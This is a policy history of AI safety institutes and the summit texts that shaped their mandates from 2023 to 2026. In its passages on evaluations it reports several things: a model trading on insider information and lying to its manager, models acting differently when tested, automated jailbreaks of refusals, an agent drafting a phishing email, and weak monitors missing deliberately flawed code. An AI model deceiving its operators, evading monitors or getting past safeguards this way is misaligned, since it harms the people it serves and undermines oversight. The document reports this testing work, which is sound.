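# How summit declarations and political branding shaped the mandates of AI safety institutes, 2023 to 2026

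## What AI safety institutes do and what sets their mandates

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies the risks they pose. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, the month the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with such a body by autumn 2024, the others being the EU, Singapore, France and Canada. The British, American and Japanese institutes had the most in common. All three were technical organisations inside government that dealt with the safety of advanced AI, left the rest of AI policy to other offices, and had no regulatory powers. The ten members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) also described themselves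 as "technical organisations" when they launched it that November.

Some AI safety institutes do not use that name. Singapore gave the role to its existing Digital Trust Centre, and France has an AI Evaluation Center. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the abbreviation AISI. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The UK and US institutes both work mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

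### Why governments wanted their own testers

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, explains why the government created it. Developers ran most of the existing tests themselves, to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the institute, said in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The paper adds that some tests related to national security required sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. The government also thought it understood AI too poorly to write effective rules for it. It gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

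The UK institute advises but does not regulate. It can ask for information, but it cannot demand it, set conditions or punish those who break them. Its founders ruled out pass/fail tests, said it would not certify any system as "safe", and left decisions on release to others. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes the institute as "a secondary check". The EU AI Office, by contrast, regulates the whole AI market in the Union, in addition to evaluating general-purpose models and representing the EU among the institutes.

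Araujo and colleagues saw advantages in an institute having no enforcement duties. It can stay small, hire specialists and keep out of political fights, and companies may cooperate anyway because they fear tougher rules if they refuse. That fear lasts only while the threat is credible, and cooperation has had gaps. A committee of MPs found in 2024 that the UK institute had failed to get some developers' models for testing before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that the developer Anthropic had withheld its latest model, a story repeated in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. By 12 October the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

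The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a regulator that can compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Ministers took a step in that direction in October 2026, when they tabled a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their platforms, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

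### Kinds of evaluation

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Capability evaluations measure what the model can do. The cheapest are sets of questions. AISI asked a series of models 101 microbiology questions, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Human uplift studies cost more because they compare people who have a model with people who have only existing tools such as web search. Agent evaluations give a model tools and a long task. One AISI evaluation is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster.

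Behavioural evaluations measure what a model tends to do when left to choose. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, put a language model in charge of a fictional company's shares, told it that insider trading was illegal, warned it that the company might go bankrupt, and gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied to its manager about it. AISI showed the demonstration at Bletchley but cautioned that it did not indicate how likely such behaviour was in real use. Tests like this provide evidence on loss of control, meaning harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Their weakness is that a model may recognise the test and behave differently, a problem AISI now studies in its own right.

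Safeguard evaluations measure how well a model's refusals and filters hold up under attack. The New York Times described four AISI experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they ran an algorithm that sent thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

Other evaluations concern effects on society, such as bias and manipulation. In an early one, AISI made up profiles of teenagers and had a language model recommend careers for them. For a teenager interested in French and history with affluent parents, the model picked diplomat 93% of the time and historian 4%. With less affluent parents, it picked diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%.

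An institute's needs vary with the type of evaluation. Question sets require computing time and a few experts to write them. Uplift and manipulation studies require human participants and ethical oversight. Biology, chemistry and cyber work requires specialists, some of whom need classified knowledge, and AISI draws part of its staff from the intelligence agencies. The UK government promised AISI priority access to national computing facilities at the start, but staff are harder to find. AISI had two dozen researchers in February 2024 and roughly 100 employees by May 2026. It pays staff below senior level at most £145,000, and many employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

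What an institute can test also depends on its access to the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, testers can only send prompts and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal signals. White-box access covers the weights (the numbers that training produces), the training data and the development records. Black-box access is enough to attack a model's safeguards, but working out why a model lied would probably take more. AISI's researchers do not learn how developers train the leading models.

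Pre-deployment tests take place before a model's release, with the developer's permission, while there is still time to fix what the testers find. No institute can test every model this way. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. In its early days, it chose models by estimated risk, which it judged roughly by the computing power used to train them and how accessible they were expected to be.

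### The parts of a mandate

A mandate is what a government tells an institute to do and allows it to do. It usually starts with a founding text that states the scope. The UK's is detailed, yet AISI staff later recalled in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that "there was no playbook for what an AI Safety Institute should be." Summit declarations can influence the scope by putting a risk on the agenda. But they are political agreements between governments without binding legal force, so they cannot fund testers or give an institute access to a model. The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed to cooperate "in line with our mandates", so each could still do only what its own government allowed.

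Estimates of the funding gap between the UK and US institutes differ widely. The New York Times compared £360m of government money for the UK institute (about $480m) with about $10m for the American one in 2026, an apparent ratio of 48 to 1. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the gap at almost six to one, with $15m on the American side because it counted half of a two-year loan. The two estimates are consistent only if the £360m covers several years. Roll Call (2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, a congressman working on legislation for the US institute, told colleagues in June 2026 that nobody could yet say exactly how much money it needed.

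An institute's reporting line affects whose priorities it puts first. The UK institute began directly under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US institute is part of NIST, the federal standards agency within the Department of Commerce. Transformer reported that some lawmakers have considered moving it to another department because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which a safety tester may sometimes hinder. Legislators have less influence over these bodies than ministers do. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the UK institute's director that a Commons committee had waited almost two months for a reply to its request to meet.

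Institutes get access to models through testing agreements, which developers enter voluntarily. These agreements can also shape an institute's work. For example, the partnership that AISI announced with Microsoft in May 2026 covers high-risk capabilities, safeguards and societal resilience. The last part is the right to publish. AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and said early on that it would release only some of its results. In June 2026, the US administration stopped the US institute from publishing its model assessments, though testing continued.

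### Why a speech can redirect an institute

Neither the UK nor the US institute began with a statute of its own. Radmore reported in *Government responds on governance of AI* that UK ministers had promised to put theirs on a statutory footing. But when asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025) replied for the government in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, and made no commitment to grant them. FedScoop noted in June 2026 that the US institute lacked formal authorisation from Congress.

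Ministers have to go back to the legislature to change duties set by statute, but a unit they have created inside a department has only the duties they give it, and they can change those at any time. The public learns of the changes through a speech or press release. Kyle (2025), then the UK technology secretary, announced his institute's new name at a security conference in Munich and wrote to the chair of the relevant Commons committee ten days later. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the first American renaming in a press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. Narayan (2026), the UK's AI minister, used a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, to give the UK institute a significant role in technical standards.

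A minister who redirects an institute informally still cannot talk a developer into handing over a model or spend money the legislature has not granted, and staff who dislike the new direction can leave. The informality also let the UK move quickly, from announcing a taskforce to opening an institute in about seven months.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give the US institute a legal basis, cleared a House committee on 25 June 2026, a week after its introduction, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Transformer judged that the bill would write the institute's present work into law and make it harder for a hostile administration to eliminate. Such a law protects the testers' jobs better than their influence, since nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies had any legal duty to listen to them at the time.

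### Four measures and an invented example

When a government redirects an institute, four things can change, and they need not change together:

- its name
- its stated scope, meaning the risks that ministers and official texts assign to it
- its resources and authority, which include money, staff, computing power, access to models and legal powers
- its technical output: the evaluations it runs, the methods and guidance it produces, and how much of this it publishes

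NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) uses a new term for an existing line of work. The US institute, by then on its third name, released the draft for comment in November 2026. The title uses "SI", for super intelligence, where it would once have used "AI", but the UK institute was already setting out to measure uplift in February 2024.

A hypothetical institute has 1,000 tester-hours a quarter, which it divides among cyber, biology, loss of control and bias. Each quarter it publishes two reports on cyber, two on loss of control and three on bias, but none on biology because the results are too sensitive. If a minister tells it to drop bias, the 150 hours it spent on that work might go to biology, or the minister might take them away. Outsiders could not tell which from the published reports.

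| Invented institute, per quarter | Before | Bias hours move to biology | Bias hours disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Biology | 300 | 450 | 300 |
| Loss of control | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Bias | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Total tester-hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 850 |
| Public reports | 7 | 4 | 4 |

The two outcomes look identical from outside: the scope statement no longer mentions bias, and the institute publishes four reports instead of seven. Someone counting publications would conclude that the institute had shrunk by 43%, when it had lost no hours in the first case and 15% in the second. In the second case, the institute could also truthfully say that biology's share of its work had risen from 30% to 35%, although the hours spent on biology had not increased. Accounts or staffing figures would show which outcome had occurred, but probably months later. The middle column is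 also optimistic, because it assumes that biologists can immediately replace people who study bias. If the institute had quietly wound down its bias work a year earlier, the order would change only the wording.

### What else changed at the same time

If an institute does more cyber testing a year after being renamed, the cause may be the new name or the improvement in models over the same period. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament about AISI tests, published in May 2026, that measured the length of cyber tasks the leading models could reliably finish. That length had been doubling every five months since late 2024. The tests were published fifteen months after the UK renaming, enough time for three doublings, or tasks eight times as long. An institute under any name would probably have spent more hours on cyber testing.

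The governments overseeing the institutes also changed. The UK institute has served under Sunak, Keir Starmer and, since July 2026, Andy Burnham (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). Joe Biden's administration launched the US institute and Donald Trump's renamed it. When a new government gives an institute both a new name and new priorities, the change of government may explain both, and the name may have had very little effect by itself.

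The founding paper of 2023 had already put "both AI safety and security" within the UK institute's scope. By February 2024, a year before the renaming, AISI had narrowed its work on misuse (harm that people do with a model) to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological risks. The new name cannot have started that focus, though it may have strengthened it. If an institute that kept its name made the same shift, better models would be a likelier explanation than the renaming.

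An institute's scope can also grow without a change of name. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reported incidents in which AI agents took consequential actions their operators had not intended. In October, the Cabinet Office announced that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to such incidents.

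## The Bletchley summit and the first two institutes, 2023

The UK institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers set up mainly to promote the use of AI. On 24 April 2023 Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of data and can do many kinds of tasks. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would fund infrastructure for these models and procurement for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers wanted "sovereign" national capability and cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple the growth rate of productivity. They mostly treated safety as a way to win the public's trust, though they also wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer" for it.

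### A taskforce changes its purpose, then its name

The emphasis moved towards safety in June. Sunak told London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models, but it was unclear what data they would share, according to Engadget's *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government*. On 18 June the government made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chair of the taskforce. His priority was safety research ahead of a global summit that Britain would host later that year, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models.

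Hogarth wrote in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) that he found one frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience, in a department of about 1,500 civil servants. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of experience between them. The advisory board included AI scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, as well as a deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The outside partners included ARC Evals, which had tested whether models could replicate and adapt on their own, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which lent two people to help design social evaluations.

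The body became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the new name was "explicitly acknowledging its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". It had held that role since June, nearly three months before the name change, and its £100 million in funding stayed the same.

When the taskforce became an institute in November, its work on finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British capability stayed with the department (Markson, 2023). The institute took over the safety research, the evaluations and the research team, which by 30 October had 150 years of combined experience and 11 partner organisations (Hogarth, 2023). The government promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

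### The institute came before the Declaration

Sunak announced on 26 October 2023 at the Royal Society, six days before the summit opened, that the UK would establish "the world's first AI Safety Institute" (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). Governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. On 2 November a smaller group of leaders and companies met to discuss testing, and the UK government launched the institute and published its founding paper. Donelan (2023) gave the same dates for the announcement and the paper to a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*.

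The UK government's print file for the paper is time-stamped 1 pm on 1 November, but the published paper refers to principles "agreed at the 2023 Global AI Safety Summit" that appear in the testing statement of 2 November. Officials had probably settled the conclusions of the 2 November session before it began, as is normal for summits.

Hogarth later gave a different account in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024). He wrote that the demonstrations that opened the summit, and a discussion paper on AI risks that the government published shortly before it, led Sunak and Donelan to put the taskforce on a longer-term basis. Sunak had already announced the institute before the demonstrations, so they cannot have led to the decision, but work on the discussion paper might have.

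The Declaration therefore cannot explain why the institute exists. The summit is a more plausible explanation, because it gave ministers and staff a deadline. In his September report, Hogarth told potential recruits that the summit was eight weeks away. As host, Sunak's government also needed something to show its guests, and it presented the institute as Britain's contribution to the collaboration on testing.

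The summit added one job to the institute's mandate, which was to serve as secretariat for a report on the state of AI science. Countries at the summit agreed to support the report, with Bengio as chair. Sunak had proposed it on 26 October, using the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as his model, but he needed other governments to make it international. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN were discussing it by early 2024. The Declaration also committed its signatories to meet again that year, so institutes would have further summits to prepare for.

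### What 28 countries signed

The EU and 28 countries, including the US, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Kenya, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined in October 2024. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, nine of the original 28 countries did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, where much of the earlier diplomacy on AI had taken place.

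China was the most important of the nine. Sunak defended inviting it by arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. China's presence probably narrowed the conversation. CSIS observed that the discussion of cyberattacks seemed to deal only with non-state attackers, although many people working on AI and cybersecurity in Washington worried most about China.

The signatories named two groups of risks and treated them differently. One group arises where people already use AI, such as in housing, employment and justice, and includes bias, unfairness, loss of privacy and deceptive content. The signatories called these issues "critically important" and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them".

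The other group of risks arises at the frontier of AI, where the governments named deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", in effect loss of control. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The governments set an agenda for joint work only on the frontier risks. They would build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and develop domestic policies, which could differ with national circumstances.

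The governments placed most of the responsibility for testing on developers, especially those building unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems. They encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. They were to include evaluation metrics, testing tools and "relevant public sector capability" in their own national policies. They did not mention an institute, set a budget or ask any company to hand over a model.

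### The Declaration beside the founding paper

The institute's founding paper is far more specific. In it, the UK government gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing foundational research on AI safety, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The research would focus on subjects that industry and universities neglected. To share information, the institute might also act as a trusted go-between for companies, because competition law and intellectual property concerns limited what they could tell each other.

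The paper also lists what the first evaluations would probably cover. The table sets that list beside the risks in the Declaration.

| Risk | Bletchley Declaration | Founding paper's evaluation priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Special concern | Yes |
| Biological misuse | Special concern, as "biotechnology" | Yes |
| Chemical misuse, weapons acquisition | Not named | Yes |
| Disinformation | Yes | Yes |
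| Loss of control | Yes, in general terms | Yes: deceiving operators, self-replication, adapting to human intervention |
| Bias and privacy | Yes, among the wider issues | Yes |
| Psychological harm, effects on democracy | Not named | Yes |
| Weak safeguards, insecure model weights | Not named | Yes |
| AI used to build more powerful AI | Not named | Possibly |
| Lack of explainability | Yes, among the wider issues | No |
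| Digital divide between countries | Yes | No |

Every frontier risk that the signatories singled out also appears in the paper. That overlap is weak evidence of influence, because the British government hosted the summit and wrote the paper. The declaration and the paper also had a common forerunner, a discussion paper that the UK government (2023) published in the last week of October, which covered misuse, social harms and loss of control. AISI later traced its agenda to that discussion paper and to conversations with industry and academics.

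A tester could design experiments for most of the risks that appear only in the founding paper, such as whether a model deceives its operator or how easily its safeguards break. The digital divide matters to many of the countries at the summit, but an institute could not measure it by testing a model.

The paper also defined two terms that became relevant when ministers renamed the institute. "AI safety" meant preventing almost any kind of harm from AI, deliberate or accidental, to individuals or to the whole world. "AI security" was much narrower and meant protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and leaks. Under these definitions, a criminal using a chatbot to plan a cyberattack was a safety problem.

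### Why London and Washington each wanted an institute

Sunak's speech was partly a pitch to investors. He argued that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment, and he advertised Britain's tax regime, its visas for entrepreneurs and the AI companies that had chosen it for their European headquarters. He also refused to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. An institute suited that position because it let him act on the risks without imposing legal duties on the companies he was trying to attract.

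Sunak also faced an election by January 2025, and his party was far behind in the polls. Parts of the speech sound like campaigning. He promised voters "peace of mind" and said he would not put short-term demands ahead of the country's long-term interest. On 2 November he followed the summit with a public conversation with Elon Musk, which PoliticsHome had reported as a surprise addition. The electoral motive is an inference from the timing and tone, and it cannot be the whole explanation, since Labour kept the institute after winning in July 2024.

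Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, two days before the summit. The order required companies training the most powerful models to report to the federal government and share the results of their safety tests. The general threshold was 10^26 computing operations used in training, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. CSIS called biosecurity one of the few subjects on which the sprawling order was specific.

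Biden's order legally required developers to report information to US officials, a power the UK institute lacked. It also told NIST, the future home of the US institute, to write guidelines for testing AI, though it did not itself create an institute. The order was easy to undo, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November, while she was in London for the summit. It would evaluate the most advanced models, according to *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023), by Privacy Laws & Business. Harris also questioned her hosts' idea of AI safety. In a speech at the US embassy that day, she described an elderly man losing his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" An order as long as the US executive order on AI takes months to draft, so the summit could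 have affected its date more than its content. But the order, the announcement and the speech, all within three days, allowed the US to arrive with its own rules, institute and account of the risks.

Sunak's "world's first" institute had therefore been the only one for less than a week. On 2 November, the British government announced a partnership with its American counterpart in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, where Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, said the two would work "in lockstep".

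The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement from that day's session on testing, also favoured Washington. In it, governments recognised their growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". Most of the leading developers were American, so this gave the US first claim to oversee testing of the most important models. Countries where people only used the models kept the right to protect their own citizens. Whoever proposed the wording, it left the UK institute dependent on the goodwill of foreign companies and on cooperation with their government.

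### What companies promised and what the institute could test

A much smaller group backed the testing statement than backed the Declaration. It consisted of ten countries and the EU, without China, and ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Only three companies had promised Britain access in June, and the longer list was probably the summit's most useful result for the institute.

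It is harder to establish what they had agreed to, because the government described it in increasingly firm terms. In the statement, leaders and companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on testing the next generation of models. In the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), published the same day, they had "agreed to state-led testing" before release. A week later, in his *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the minister Paul Scully told Parliament of "a joint agreement for frontier AI models to be tested for safety" before and after their launch.

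None of these texts specifies which models a company would submit, how long before release it would submit them, or how deeply testers could examine them, and none sets a penalty for refusing. Some participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis, that developers might have to prove a model safe before deploying it, and that governments should test models early in training. The chair left these issues for later summits.

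The June pledge did not automatically extend to the institute. In September the Frontier AI Taskforce had reported that companies were committed to "deep model access", but in the founding paper ministers wrote only that they would seek the same access for the institute.

In one of the institute's early experiments for the summit, the security firm Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into separate tasks and compared how language models and experts performed on each. It found a limited number of tasks in which a model already on the market might help a novice. Because experts made these judgements, the experiment could not measure how much help a novice would actually get. In a separate project with the company Faculty, users broke a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts. More sophisticated attacks took a couple of hours.

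Two other demonstrations concerned loss of control. METR, formerly ARC Evals, showed an AI agent instructed to steal a student volunteer's login details. The agent planned the scam, researched its target and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from. Redwood Research had a strong model write deliberately flawed code and a weaker model check it. The weaker model missed the flaws about half the time, which suggests that using weaker models to supervise stronger ones may not be enough. AISI did not present any of these demonstrations as robust evaluations.

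On 5 February 2024 Hogarth reported that the institute had started pre-deployment testing, and that he wanted to more than double its technical team, to 50 to 60 people, by the end of the year. By May the team had just over 30. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published just before the Seoul summit, mentions one unnamed frontier model that the institute had tested before its release. The institute may have tested more, since Hogarth also wrote of "real engagement" from the leading companies. Six months after Bletchley, it had published results only for models that were already public.

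### Frontier risks and present harms

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. The campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, and the signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, which Cantwell-Corn (2023) wrote for Connected by Data, sets out the signatories' case.

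The signatories objected that workers and communities affected by AI would have little say at the summit, while the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules for those systems. They also thought the summit was too concerned with remote "existential risks" when algorithms were already being used to fire people, profile them unfairly for loans and direct discredited forms of policing. They argued that dealing with such harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

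Some critics also distrusted the word "frontier". When four AI companies launched an industry body in July 2023, they defined frontier models as ones that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute called the word "an undefinable moving-target term" that spared existing models from regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Read literally, the companies' definition excludes every model on the market. The UK government's definition covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced existing ones, which included the leading products but still left out most of the software the letter was about.

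The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, explained that the summit would concentrate on misuse and loss of control because the organisers considered those risks new and urgent. They also considered misinformation, bias and mass automation important, but did not want to duplicate the work on wider harms already under way at the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and national governments. They limited attendance to around 100 to keep the discussion focused. According to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*, Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, blamed the limit on the small venue.

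About 150 people attended the summit. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees (2023) includes critics of the industry such as the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, which the letter's organisers also counted among their supporters. CSIS reported that most of the civil society groups in town met at the British Library instead. The chair's summary recorded calls to tackle current harms with the same energy as frontier risks.

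The organisers' division of labour was reasonable, since a team of two dozen specialists in advanced AI would have been a strange choice to inspect a lender's scoring software, which is not a frontier model. But it depended on somebody else inspecting such software. Britain relied on existing regulators and a white paper for this, and the government had still introduced no new AI legislation by May 2024.

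The institute's scope was also wider than the summit's. Sunak had promised it would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, and societal impacts were one of the four evaluation priorities in the founding paper. At Bletchley the institute showed work on bias as well as on cyberattacks. Its researchers had repeated an earlier study of image generators and found that newer models produced better pictures with the same stereotypes. In February 2024 Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, joined to lead the research on societal impacts.

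That research took longer to produce results. The institute was still working out ethical oversight and data protection for its studies of people. The results it published in May 2024 covered cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, but not societal impacts, the priority closest to the complaints in the open letter.

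## The Seoul summit and the spread of institutes, 2024

South Korea and the UK hosted the second AI summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second. The Bletchley organisers had concentrated on frontier risks, but the Seoul hosts made innovation and inclusivity priorities alongside safety. Leaders also endorsed AI safety institutes by name, which they had not done in the Bletchley Declaration.

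### Why the hosts widened the agenda

President Yoon Suk Yeol proposed safety, innovation and inclusivity as the three values for AI in his opening remarks, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024). He and Sunak had already promoted the same three in a joint newspaper article, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*. In South Korea, Maeil Business Newspaper's *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit* called the consensus on innovation and inclusiveness, as well as safety, the summit's biggest achievement.

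South Korea had commercial reasons to want the summit to cover more than safety. It is a leading producer of memory chips and has its own AI developers, such as Naver. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opening Remarks* to a forum on AI governance warned that differing national rules make compliance harder for industry. Ministers at the summit also agreed to encourage the use of low-power AI chips, which Korean firms were developing. The Asia Business Daily put this agreement in its headline, *"Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*.

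Adding innovation was easy for Sunak, who had already refused to "rush to regulate". His government mainly wanted Seoul to continue what it had started. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan described the agreements as the beginning of "Phase Two of our AI Safety agenda" and promised the UK would keep its leading role. Sunak called a general election the same day, and his party lost it in July.

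Inclusivity gave developing countries a reason to take part. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Indonesia backed the ministers' statement, which promises cooperation on research and training.

Safety still took up the most space in the ministers' statement, with six numbered paragraphs, compared with four for innovation and three for inclusivity, the two new themes. Ministers also described severe risks more precisely than governments had at Bletchley.

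### What the four texts asked of institutes

Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) on 21 May. The declaration supported efforts to "create or expand" AI safety institutes, research programmes or "other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". Almost any public body working on AI would fit that description. The leaders also wanted these bodies to cooperate on safety research and share best practices.

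The same leaders annexed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which has the most to do with institutes. They described the institutes' work as research, testing and guidance on "commercially and publicly available AI systems". Read literally, that leaves out military systems and models that a company uses only internally. They wanted the institutes' methods to be compatible, so that one could make use of another's results. They also listed what cooperation might involve:

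- sharing information about models' capabilities, limits and risks
- monitoring harms and safety incidents
- exchanging evaluations and datasets, or building them together
- setting up shared technical resources
- keeping research secure

The leaders introduced the list with "may include", so no institute had to do anything on it. They expressed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network but gave no date, budget or list of members.

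On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to share evaluation datasets through their institutes and write joint testing guidelines, and they wanted tests to account for different cultures and languages. They also recognised their role in promoting outside evaluations of dangerous models "developed in our jurisdictions", keeping the Bletchley testing statement's preference for home governments.

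The ministers named two capabilities that could pose severe risks: giving non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or replicating without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. They did not give this job to the institutes, although an agreed threshold would have given testers something definite to test against. They also did not mention cyberattacks, which had been a special concern at Bletchley.

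Sixteen companies from the US, China, the Middle East and elsewhere signed the fourth text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, groups their promises under three outcomes: managing the risks of their frontier models, being accountable for doing so, and being open about their approach. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit, explaining how it would measure risks and when it would hold a model back. The companies also agreed to consider outside evaluations where appropriate, including those by their home governments, but did not promise any institute access to their models.

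### From the Seoul signatories to the Network

The founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes were not the same group as the Seoul signatories, though secondary accounts sometimes treat them as such. The leaders who signed the Declaration and the Statement of Intent represented Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU. The Network's ten founding members were all of these except Germany and Italy, plus Kenya, which had signed only the ministers' statement. The US government confirmed the change in September, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*.

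Membership evidently did not require an institute, since Kenya had none. Germany and Italy may not have joined separately because the European Commission already represented them indirectly, and an African member suited the Network's aim of including countries "at all levels of development". These motives are a guess, but they fit the agenda set in Seoul.

The ministers' statement had a third set of signatories. This list left out Brazil, China and Ireland, which were on the original Bletchley list, and added Mexico and New Zealand. China sent representatives to Seoul and joined the ministers' discussion of safety, but did not sign.

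Accounts also differ on when the Network began. Raimondo announced its launch at Seoul, but its members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. By then Donald Trump had won the US election on a party platform that promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI, so the US institute's own future was uncertain when it was about to chair the Network.

Raimondo told the meeting that advancing AI as fast as possible without thinking about the consequences "isn't the smart thing to do", TIME reported. According to a NIST fact sheet, the organisers announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images and sound made by AI.

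The International Network of AI Safety Institutes chose four areas of work in its mission statement. Research, testing and guidance matched the functions that leaders had described in Seoul. The fourth, inclusion, meant sharing information and tools with countries in all regions. The members qualified their plans in all four areas with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Because the text was so cautious, the outgoing US administration risked little by signing it, and the incoming one could ignore it without breaking a promise.

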